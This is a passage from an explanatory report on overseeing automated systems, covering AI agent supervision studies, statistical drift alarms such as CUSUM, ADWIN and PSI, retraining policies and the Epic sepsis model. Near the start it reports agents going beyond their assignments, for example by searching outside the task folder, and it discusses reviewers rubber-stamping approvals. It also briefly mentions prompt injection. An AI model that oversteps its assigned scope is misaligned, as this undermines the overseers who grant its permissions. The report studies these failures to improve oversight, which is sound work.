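This association may not mean that checking prevents mistakes, because an agent that inspects its data may be more careful in other ways too. Jiang and Colditz estimate that if the link is causal, having every agent check as often as the top quarter did would reduce wrong answers by about 7%, with an interval from 0% to 14%. Checking also fell from 83% of the first ten tasks to 68% of the last ten, yet wrong answers did not increase. A trial in which randomly chosen agents were told to check their data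 would be better evidence on whether to give that instruction.

The finding also concerns agents' checks on themselves, so it can't show how often a person should check.

In the same paper, Jiang and Colditz recorded how often a second group of 200 agents went beyond their assignments, for instance by searching the system outside the task folder. This happened in 18% of tasks, and the rate hardly changed over 18 tasks, which is a reason to keep reviewing agents after a good start.

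### How often people step in

Most organisations seem to have let agents take only a few steps on their own, at least in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed the answers about 86 systems in use or on trial. In 68% of them, the agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would still finish only about 35% of ten-step runs without an error.

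Teams told the researchers that they limited their agents to keep control, giving up some capability. The survey ran from July to October 2025 and reached people largely through events and professional networks around the University of California, Berkeley. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed rates for the whole industry. Newer agents may run for longer.

They also interviewed 20 teams, 15 of which had agents that could work in the background, some of them overnight. A checkpoint in the middle of an overnight job could leave the agent waiting until morning. For such work, a team may get more from carefully reviewing the plan before the job starts and then reviewing the finished batch.

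Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks permission for each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Interruptions by users also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to 9%, according to learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*.

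Growing trust is only one possible reason. Anthropic's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that some users may be changing a default setting to suit their preferences. The increase in interruptions also has more than one possible explanation. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* associates it with complex tasks, which experienced users may attempt more often. Also, users who have stopped approving each step can intervene only by interrupting the agent.

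When Claude Code asks for permission to run a single command, users nearly always approve it. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) describes the prompts as rubber stamps, and Resilient Cyber gives a rate of 93%. Neither number shows how carefully users read the commands. If 3% of commands were harmful, users who approved 97% of all commands could have stopped every harmful one or none of them. To find out, researchers would have to plant harmful commands and count how many of them users refuse.

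### Whether agents wear out their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents gradually destroys the abilities people need to supervise them, and that this is a worse problem than inattention.

Mitchell and colleagues start their argument with the user's workload. The user has a task to finish and must also judge whether each of the agent's actions is safe, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. After many routine requests for approval, people approve without thinking. They also get less practice at the underlying work, so they become worse at spotting when the agent has done it badly. Mitchell and colleagues take this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that better machines leave their operators less prepared for the rare cases when they fail. She called this an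 irony of automation.

User approvals could also create a feedback loop. Developers may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training would favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, making mistakes even harder for the next users to notice.

Experiments on monitoring automation support the first part of the argument well, but the claim about lasting damage has less support. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or from programmers' accounts of their own experience, and the training loop they describe is a prediction.

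They consider the objection that people will adapt, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the user has to keep in mind. The Claude Code figures would fit adaptation if experienced users were interrupting at the right moments, but the figures don't show whether those interruptions caught mistakes.

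A more practical reply is to ask people for fewer approvals. The software developer Simon Willison thinks that Claude Code's auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions, is safer than asking a person to click "OK" every few steps, but he notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases he discusses. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

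Mitchell and colleagues agree with part of this. They recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement, and they want agents to finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review as a whole. This is close to the intermediate checks that Zhou and colleagues' participants preferred. But Mitchell and colleagues disagree that better tools are enough. They say organisations must also give reviewers breaks, rotate them, have them regularly do the work without AI, and plant known errors.

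The Magentic-UI studies give them some support, since a better interface made reviewers more confident without helping them catch more wrong results.

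## Statistical alarms and how fast they can detect a fault

A computer program can check every decision a system makes without getting tired or bored. A statistical alarm goes off when a number calculated from recent decisions, such as the share that turned out to be wrong, crosses a threshold. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains that a lower threshold detects faults sooner but causes more false alarms. The size of the fault, the number of decisions and the wait for outcomes limit how quickly an alarm can detect a fault without causing too many false alarms.

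### Control charts

A control chart, the factory method Duncan's cost model was built for, compares each new sample with a fixed limit. Suppose the invented lender learns immediately which of its 1,000 daily decisions are wrong, and 2% normally are. The standard error of the daily error rate is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. With the usual limit of three standard errors above the normal rate, the alarm sounds on any day when the error rate exceeds about 3.3%. Chance alone triggers it on about one normal day in 400.

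If the error rate jumps to 4%, the alarm has about an 85% chance of sounding each day, so it usually sounds on the first or second day. If the rate rises only to 2.5%, the daily chance is about 5% and the alarm takes three weeks on average. The chart is slow to detect small increases because it uses only one day's data at a time. Twenty days in a row at 2.5% would be strong evidence of a fault, but each day might fall below the limit.

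Sampling more often also brings more false alarms. Ho (2023), in *Shewhart control chart*, calculates that a chart with limits of three standard errors gives a false alarm every 370 hours on average if staff sample hourly, and every 185 hours if they sample every half hour. Ho's formula for the mean detection delay is the same as the one for imperfect reviews, T(1/q − 1/2), where q is the chance that one sample triggers the alarm.

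A control chart can also track inputs, which are available before outcomes. If applicants' monthly incomes have a standard deviation of $2,500, the average of 1,000 incomes has a standard error of about $79. The payroll company's yearly figures raised that average by $440, more than five standard errors, so a chart of average income would almost certainly have triggered an alarm on the first day. It would not have detected a change in how often people with a given income repay.

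### CUSUM

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from one decision to the next. E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954. Each decision gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely its result would be with the fault than without it. To detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, the scores are:

wrong decision: ln(0.04/0.02) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

correct decision: ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ −0.021

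The program adds each score to a running sum, resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h. The resets stop months of good results from hiding a new fault. At the normal 2% error rate, the scores average −0.0063, so the sum stays near zero. At 4%, they average 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206, or about 0.0079, so the sum rises.

*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower limit of e^h decisions on the average time to a false alarm, where h is the threshold. A threshold of 11.5 therefore keeps false alarms at least about 100,000 decisions apart on average, which is 100 days for this lender. Once the error rate has doubled, the sum takes roughly 11.5/0.0079, or 1,450 decisions, to reach the threshold, which is a day and a half.

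This limit is very conservative. A closer approximation puts the average gap between false alarms at about 20 million decisions. If the lender would accept one false alarm every 100,000 decisions, a threshold of about 6.2 would be enough, and the delay would fall to about 700 decisions. The lender could find the right threshold by running the chart on simulated normal data.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts Gary Lorden's 1971 proof that, when false alarms are rare, CUSUM's worst-case delay in detecting a change is close to the shortest possible. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, according to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009). The standard proofs assume that results are independent and that the error rates before and after the change are known.

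A chart designed for a 4% error rate can miss smaller rises, because at any rate below about 2.9% the scores are negative on average and the sum keeps returning to zero. The lender could run a second CUSUM designed for 2.5%. With about the same rate of false alarms as the daily control chart, it would detect a rise to 2.5% in about a week instead of three.

### The wait for outcomes

Now suppose the lender learns whether a decision was wrong only after 90 days. Even a well-designed CUSUM then receives no evidence of the fault until 90 days after it begins. The table uses a threshold of 11.5 and a chart designed for each new error rate.

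| New error rate (normally 2%) | Decisions needed for an alarm | Days with immediate outcomes | Days with outcomes after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 220 | 0.2 | 90.2 |
| 4% | 1,450 | 1.5 | 91.5 |
| 3% | 5,200 | 5.2 | 95.2 |
| 2.5% | 19,500 | 19.5 | 109.5 |
| 2.2% | 116,000 | 116 | 206 |

When the error rate doubles, over 98% of the detection delay is spent waiting for outcomes. The lender makes about 1,800 extra wrong decisions before the alarm, and a perfect detection algorithm would prevent only about 30 of them. The choice of algorithm matters more for small rises, where gathering enough evidence to trigger the alarm takes as long as waiting for outcomes.

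In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) measured the same effect. Without a label delay, the detector found a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes after 1,300 samples. With delays of 1,000 and 2,000 samples, it took 2,300 and 3,300 samples, respectively.

Human reviewers can supply labels sooner. If they judge 100 random decisions a day and recognise every error, the CUSUM has its 1,450 results in about 15 days instead of 91.5. If they recognise only half of the errors, the error rate they report rises from 1% to 2%, and a CUSUM designed for that change takes about 29 days. Even mediocre reviews can therefore be faster than waiting for perfect outcome data, provided the reviewers can recognise this kind of error at all.

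### Adaptive windows

CUSUM needs a target error rate, which the lender may not know. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, works without one. It keeps a window of recent results and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. With 10,000 results, it might compare the first 8,000 with the last 2,000, then the first 9,000 with the last 1,000. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance can plausibly explain, ADWIN reports a change and discards the oldest results. Otherwise the window keeps growing, so ADWIN can detect smaller differences.

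ADWIN can detect a change of unknown size in any average. When it tracks errors, it must wait for outcomes, as CUSUM does. Slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden break because both parts of the window contain some of the change. Like the other methods here, ADWIN cannot detect a fault that was present from the start, such as the one in Commonwealth Bank's calculator.

### Comparing inputs with the past

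Banks may wait a year to learn whether a credit model predicted defaults correctly, so they also compare current applicants with the ones used to build the model. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). To calculate it, an analyst divides an input such as income into groups and compares each group's past share, q, with its current share, p:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

It is zero if nothing has changed. According to the rule of thumb in *Metric Hub* (2026), a value below 0.1 means a very slight change, and a value above 0.2 means a significant one.

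By this rule, PSI would have missed the lender's fault. Suppose the lender divides applicants into ten income groups of equal size, and the fault moves the 20 misread applicants each day from the lowest group to the highest. The lowest group shrinks from 10% to 8% and the highest grows from 10% to 12%, which gives a PSI of 0.008. That is less than the average PSI of about 0.009 that random variation produces in a day's 1,000 applications. PSI is better at detecting large changes in the mix of applicants than a severe error in a few files.

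In small samples, PSI instead tends to raise false alarms. With ten groups, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18 for a batch of 50. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data without any drift. An alarm set at 0.2 sounded on all 30 days with batches of 50, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on almost none with batches of 300 or more. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes replacing fixed thresholds with a statistical test that has known error rates.

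An analyst also can't tell from a high PSI alone what caused a change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for marketing, everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier, even though their finances haven't changed. The analyst has to investigate before deciding whether to retrain the model or repair the data.

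### Estimates of accuracy before outcomes arrive

A model's predicted probabilities also give an estimate of how often it will be wrong. If the lender's model gives 1,000 approved applicants an average repayment probability of 97%, it predicts 30 defaults. If the average for another 1,000 falls to 94% next month, it predicts 60 defaults, and the lender can see this increase long before anyone misses a payment. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) calls this method average confidence and compares it with variants, such as measuring the share of cases above a confidence threshold.

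Confidence-based estimates work if the probabilities match actual outcomes for current cases, so that 97% of people with a score of 97% repay. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) shows that the average score is then an unbiased estimate of accuracy, but that drift can break this match. If people with the same income and history begin to default more often, their scores stay the same, so the estimate does not reflect the change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that the estimates typically become too optimistic in this situation.

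The misread income field would probably have moved the estimate in the wrong direction. If a warehouse worker appeared to earn $24,000 a month, the model would predict a high chance of repayment, so the predicted default rate would fall as the lender approved worse loans.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested how much the cause of a change matters. Their model predicted which customers would leave a music streaming service. Customers became less active in one scenario, while in another a simulated database fault recorded zero activity for half of them. They then estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases the model finds with the share of its alerts that are correct.

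Importance weighting gives more weight to past customers who resemble current ones. Optimal transport matches current customers with past ones and assumes that their outcomes haven't changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

| What changed | Assuming the old F1 score still holds | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
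| The recorded data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for one cause, but for the other it did worse than assuming no change. So someone has to find out whether the customers or the records changed before trusting the estimate. Logs of failed database joins can help show which one did.

### A trading strategy that stops working

Traders learn their profit every day, but one day's result is very weak evidence of whether a strategy still works. Suppose a strategy has an expected excess return of 10% a year and a volatility of 10%, which gives it an annual Sharpe ratio (mean excess return divided by volatility) of 1. Then it stops working, and its expected excess return falls to zero.

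After t years, the average annual return is 10 percentage points lower than expected, with a standard error of 10/√t points. Dividing the shortfall by its standard error gives an expected z-score of √t. This reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, after about 3.8 years (1.96²). At that point, the actual z-score has only a 50% chance of exceeding 1.96. For an 80% chance, the trader needs about 7.8 years.

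Checking returns daily instead of annually doesn't shorten the time needed to detect a shortfall. The expected daily shortfall is about 0.04% and the daily volatility is about 0.63%, so after a year of 252 trading days the expected z-score is 1, the same as from a single annual figure. A CUSUM that averages one false alarm every 20 years would take about 3.4 years to detect the shortfall. Daily returns are more useful for detecting a change in volatility, and a few weeks of data can show that it has doubled.

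If the cause is a coding fault, other checks can find it much faster. Suppose a bug sends every tenth order twice. Its effect on returns could stay hidden for years, but a program that compares orders sent with orders intended would find the first duplicate immediately. Comparing actual positions with intended ones would also find it, as would reconciliation, which compares the firm's records with its broker's.

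These checks miss errors in the intended orders. If the code buys whenever it should sell, the firm's records and its broker's will still match. A second program that calculates the trades independently could find that error on the first day.

### The cost of looking too often

A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the lender tests 20 unrelated inputs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If it repeats the tests every week, it can expect about 52 false alarms a year. With two real faults a year, only about one alarm in 27 would be real even if the tests caught both, so the lender's analyst had some reason to blame the season.

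The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests at 0.25% each, the overall chance of a false alarm falls to about 5%, but real changes become harder to detect. A shift of three standard errors in one input would trigger a test at the 5% level 85% of the time and a test at the 0.25% level 49% of the time.

Repeatedly testing the same growing set of data causes a similar problem. If an analyst tests at the 5% level after each new batch and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten. It approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

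Responding to noise can also make a stable process worse. In an experiment that W. Edwards Deming made famous, someone drops marbles through a funnel at a target. The marbles scatter at random even when the funnel doesn't move. One of the rules in Quality America's *tampering effects and diagnosis* is to correct each error by moving the funnel the same distance in the opposite direction. Each marble's distance from the target then includes its own random error and the correction for the previous one, so the variance doubles. If the person instead moves the funnel over the spot where the last marble came to rest, the marbles wander further and further from the target, as Reshef describes in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*.

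A lender makes the first of these mistakes if it tightens its approval rules after every bad month and loosens them after every good one. If the monthly default rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, adjusting the rules to offset each month's full deviation raises the standard deviation to about 0.7 points.

The funnel experiment assumes that the right setting stays the same. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that a constant right setting is uncommon in industries such as chemical production, where frequent adjustment has worked well for decades. Sheridan's supervisor also needs to adjust the controls because the process drifts. The lender should therefore find out whether defaults vary around a stable average before deciding how strongly to react to one month's defaults.

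### Methods that allow continuous looking

Some methods let people check the data as often as they like without increasing the risk of a false alarm. One such method works like a gambler who starts with $1 and, at every decision, bets that the lender's error rate has risen from 2% to 4%. Each error doubles the gambler's money, and each correct decision reduces it by about 2%. If the error rate is still 2%, the game is fair, because 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. If the alarm is set to go off at $20, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 5%.

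Statisticians call the gambler's running total an e-process. A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates and gives a range that stays valid no matter when someone checks it.

This simple bet is slow to detect a fault that starts late. After 10,000 normal decisions, the gambler has typically lost nearly everything and needs about 8,000 decisions at the higher error rate to get back to $1. CUSUM avoids this by resetting its sum to zero, which is like giving the gambler a new dollar, but it is then certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Oda describes a compromise that starts new bets at intervals and divides the permitted false alarm risk among them.

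In Oda's experiments, ordinary repeated tests often gave confident results for borderline changes, split almost evenly between the two possible answers. The betting method gave no false alarms. Oda puts its extra delay at 20%, but also reports delays 1.8 to 2.6 times as long for clear changes, so the extra delay probably depends on the kind of change.

### How detectors perform in tests

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten detectors on 16 real and artificial datasets. It also tested three detectors with three different prediction models on one artificial dataset with gradual drift. DDM, the third detector in the table, is a control chart for a model's error rate. The ranges cover the three prediction models, and the delays include only the drifts that the detector found.

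| Detector | Mean delay (observations) | Mean gap between false alarms (observations) | Drifts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 405–603 | 4,365–9,728 | 20–40% |
| CUSUM | 841–2,858 | 28,891–91,195 | 30–60% |
| DDM | 358–2,689 | 1,408–238,456 | 40–80% |

At 1,000 decisions a day, ADWIN would give the lender a false alarm every four to ten days. DDM's false alarms were about 170 times as frequent with one prediction model as with another, so a lender can't rely on published figures for someone else's model. Across all the datasets, ADWIN found the most drifts but was prone to false alarms, and no detector was best on every measure. Iovine and colleagues used default settings, so some detectors might have done better after tuning.

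*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* included tuning and tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets with artificial changes, running 50 trials for each dataset and type of change. ABCD(X), a detector that monitors only inputs, had an F1 score of 0.98 when the columns of input data suddenly switched places, but 0 when the inputs stayed the same and some of the correct answers changed. SEED, which tracks prediction errors, scored highest on the second type of change, but reached only 0.37.

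Another detector, GMA, found nearly every change, but 92% to 95% of its alarms were false. Most detectors handled sudden changes better than gradual ones. In the tests, labels arrived immediately, so detectors that track errors would take longer in lending, where labels arrive later.

Oda compared several detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 observations, with a change halfway through all but the control streams. DDM raised false alarms in 80% of the control runs. Oda's own detector, which separates changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, detected every change after 500 to 1,650 observations and gave no false alarms in 40 runs. However, the method's inventor ran these tests, and with so few runs the detector's true false alarm rate could be as high as about 9%.

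Distinguishing between the two kinds of change can save work. Retraining after a change in how inputs relate to outcomes raised accuracy from 60% to 86% on one of Oda's streams. Retraining after a change in the inputs alone used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

In several studies, input drift was a poor predictor of lost accuracy. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) examined three datasets and found no association between drift in the inputs or predictions and changes in performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) also found clear input drift without a significant fall in performance. Performance can also fall without input drift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested input-based monitoring on about 590,000 transactions with artificial drift. The monitoring detected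 every change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only the relation between inputs and fraud.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm based on disagreement between predictive models, designed to ignore harmless drift, and reports promising results on hospital data. For most organisations, an input alarm is still best treated as a reason to open some files and find out what changed, rather than as a measurement of lost accuracy.

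### Designing an alarm

A statistical threshold is only one part of an alarm that stops a fault. The table gives a complete alarm design for the lender's misread incomes.

| Part | The lender's alarm |
|---|---|
| Measure | Average recorded income of the day's applicants, calculated every evening |
| Threshold | More than $240 above or below normal |
| Named recipient | The analyst on duty, with a named deputy |
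| Required response | Compare the ten highest incomes with payslips and record the result |
| Automatic limit | If nobody records a result within four hours, new approvals wait for a person |
| Test | Once a month, enter test applications with yearly incomes and time the response |

The lender still needs to count missed instalments, since the income alarm can't detect a change in repayment. The $240 threshold is three standard errors, which gives about one false alarm a year if incomes don't vary with the season or the day of the week. If they do, the program should compare each day with similar past days.

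A named recipient matters because a message to a group is easy for everyone to ignore. In 2012, for example, staff at Knight Capital left warning emails unread. The required check of the ten files with the highest incomes takes under an hour at five minutes a file, and the misread incomes would be among them.

The automatic limit protects the lender when the analyst is ill or asleep. For this fault, approvals would stop before the second morning, and the exposure would be about $10,000 instead of $660,000. The limit also delays honest applicants after a false alarm, so a lender with frequent false alarms might pause only large loans. A trading firm has less time, so it could cap the number of orders or the size of a position and have the software block any excess before a person reads the message.

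The monthly test should cover the whole chain, from the test applications to the analyst's recorded response and sometimes the automatic limit. Staff have to remove the test applications before they become loans. The program should also send a short message every evening to confirm that it ran, because otherwise staff can't tell a broken monitor from a normal day.

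## Field studies of models that degrade in use

Simulated data can show how quickly an alarm reacts to a fault, but not how often or how fast real models get worse. To find out, researchers follow models in use, or run them on old records in chronological order, as if the models had been in use at the time.

### Trading signals after publication

A trading signal is a feature of a company, such as growth in its inventory, that has predicted how its shares would perform compared with others. Academics find signals by searching past returns and then publish them. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 of these signals through three periods: the years the original researchers had studied, the gap between those years and publication, and the years after publication. Returns were 26% lower in the gap and 58% lower after publication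 than in the original period. A signal that had earned 1% a month would earn 0.74% in the gap and 0.42% after publication.

Part of the fall comes from overfitting. A researcher who tries hundreds of signals will find some that worked by luck and won't keep working. The economist Eugene Fama conjectured in 1991 that much of the predictability in academic studies came from this kind of data mining, according to the CFA Institute (2016). McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall as the most that data mining could explain. The true share may be smaller, since some of the fall could be due to traders who found the signal themselves or read a draft.

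They attribute the other 32 percentage points to competition. In Fortune's *Academics academia destroys stock picking strategies* (2012), McLean explains that investors read the paper and trade on the signal, which moves prices closer to fundamental values and leaves less profit for the next trader. Consistent with this explanation, returns were higher for signals concentrated in risky, thinly traded shares, which are harder for competitors to trade.

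Market changes, such as cheaper trading or new accounting rules, could also weaken a signal that nobody had published, and subtracting 26 from 58 doesn't separate the effect of such changes from that of competition. Comparing signals with different publication dates can help, because a change in the whole market would affect them all at once, while competition would follow each signal's publication.

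The estimates are also uncertain. An earlier draft, McLean and Pontiff (2013), covered 82 signals and estimated that returns fell by about 10% before publication, which was not statistically different from zero, and about 35% after it. Other researchers have since searched accounting ratios mechanically, without economic theory, and found signals whose returns faded much as those of published signals did. This makes it harder to attribute the decline to publication, although the search also turned up several themes that academics had already published.

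Whatever the cause, a trader who watches only returns will notice the decline very late. Suppose a strategy starts with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, as in the earlier trading example. A 58% fall in its expected return would take about 11 years of results to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a 26% fall would take about 57 years. The trader would do better to assume a lower return from the start and to review the strategy when the signal is published.

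### Replaying old data

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations. This is the most widely quoted figure on declining machine-learning models, but it predates most current systems. The datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, patient delays at four hospital clinics, and temperature and humidity in the Swiss city of Basel.

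In each test they simulated 20,000 deployments. For each one, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year of data before it, and tested it on data from a random number of days later. They then divided the model's mean squared error on the later data by its error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means the error has doubled.

The errors developed in several ways, with different consequences for reviewers.

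| Shape | What happened | Consequence for reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Little change | A linear model of Basel's weather stayed accurate for several years | Frequent accuracy checks would have found little |
| Gradual decline | The error grew no faster than in a straight line | Early results can help set the interval |
| Sudden decline | A neural network trained on the same weather data was accurate for a year, then began to fail | Good results in the first year don't justify a longer interval |
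| Growing spread | The typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew | Reviewers need to look beyond the average |
| Seasonal swings | Errors in predicting flight and patient delays rose and fell over the year | Each result needs comparing with the same season |

The two weather models had the same data, so a change in the weather alone can't explain why only one of them failed. Training choices also mattered. When Vela and colleagues trained the weather network on three months of history instead of a year, its seasonal errors peaked higher. So a company can't set a review interval for a new model just by looking at how its predecessor degraded.

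The 91% figure counts the combinations that got worse and doesn't measure how fast they did so. Airports and stocks make up 26 of the 32 datasets, so the 128 results are far from independent. Vela and colleagues chose datasets without gaps or the abrupt changes that cause many real failures, and models that initially explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome. Their results therefore describe decline in fairly stable conditions.

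*When to Retrain*, a newer paper, gives a reason not to apply the 91% to every system. It looked for real datasets in which a model measurably lost accuracy over time, and rejected three of the five candidates. In one, a set of 590,000 transactions for testing fraud detection, 190 of the 428 inputs had changed significantly by the second half, but accuracy did not consistently fall. In another, a model of pump failures was more than 99.97% accurate even with artificial drift added. The third, from a wind farm, didn't contain enough suitable periods to compare.

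### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Companies constantly have to decide when to replace an ageing model, but *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) notes that few machine-learning papers address the question directly. The best schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the accuracy of future models. Only the cost of retraining is easy to know in advance.

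*When to Retrain* compares three policies for retraining a model in 3,933 simulated runs, each limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The first policy retrained the model at fixed intervals, the second when the recent error rate crossed a threshold, and the third when the ADWIN detector reported a change. Some of the data were artificial, and the rest were real records of network traffic and LendingClub loans with artificial changes added. The table shows accuracy after the change.

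| Data | Fixed intervals | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never retrained | Never retrained, but updated after every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% | 77.4% |
| Network attacks | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% | 96.0% |
| LendingClub loans | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% | 71.5% |

A model that was updated slightly after every outcome did best, and full retraining did not usefully improve it. Among models that did not change between retrainings, those retrained on a fixed schedule did best on average.

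The other two policies used their retrainings badly. When a new model could go live quickly, the threshold policy used an average of 11.7 retrainings responding to random noise before the change and had none left afterwards. Its timing also depended on chance. With the same settings and a limit of five, it used all five before the change on two sets of random data and all five after it on a third. Under gradual drift, ADWIN used only 30% of the retrainings it was allowed, because the error rate never rose sharply enough to trigger it. On the fraud data, where fraud is rare and error rates fluctuate, ADWIN used all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

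A slow approval process can disrupt a fixed update schedule without anyone noticing. In one set of runs, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps, but each new model took 520 steps to train and deploy. The system couldn't start a retraining while another was under way, so it skipped every second scheduled retraining and completed about 10 instead of 20. A bank that plans monthly updates but needs five weeks to approve each one would similarly update its model every two months.

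The same delay raised the threshold policy's accuracy after a sudden change from 49.3% to 71.7%. The policy had to wait between retrainings, so about four retrainings were still available when the change came. A minimum gap between retrainings would probably have the same benefit without a slow approval process.

Reacting to errors may work better than following a fixed schedule when conditions switch back and forth. In runs where the pattern alternated every 1,000 steps, the threshold policy reached 60.1% and the fixed schedule reached 56.0%, but this difference could be due to chance.

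These results depend on outcomes arriving immediately, so updates after every outcome and error-based triggers would both work less well in lending, where outcomes arrive later. The experiments also set a strict limit on retraining for each policy, which made false alarms more harmful. A company that can pay for an extra retraining when it needs one would lose less from an early false alarm.

Triggered retraining did better in other comparisons. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) reports that models retrained at every interval were, on average, much more accurate than models that were never retrained, and that retraining only after detecting drift was about as accurate as retraining every time. The detector looked for changes in how malware samples clustered, so it didn't need to wait for errors. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) proposed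 weighing the estimated loss from keeping the old model against the cost of training a new one, and reported better accuracy with fewer retrainings. A well-chosen trigger can therefore match a fixed schedule with less work, though a badly chosen one can do worse.

Retraining a model also doesn't replace having a person look at the data. If the hypothetical lender had retrained its model on the misread incomes, the model might have learned to give less weight to high incomes. The lender would then have refused loans to some honest applicants with high incomes, and the payroll field would still have been wrong.

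### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic medical records, released a model that regularly recalculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, so even the newest data were about three years old at release.

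Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 stays in the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, and published the results in 2021. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

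The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces this gap, which looks like drift, to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of each to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model partly learned to predict what doctors already suspected. Like the error in Commonwealth Bank's calculator, the problem was part of the baseline from the first day. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

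The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation of 77,000 patients, in which the model's score depended on when the predictions were made. The model scored 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture. A hospital could have reviewed the model every week using predictions from the whole stay and concluded each time that it worked well.

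In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The first version kept running silently, so they could compare both on the same patients.

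| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
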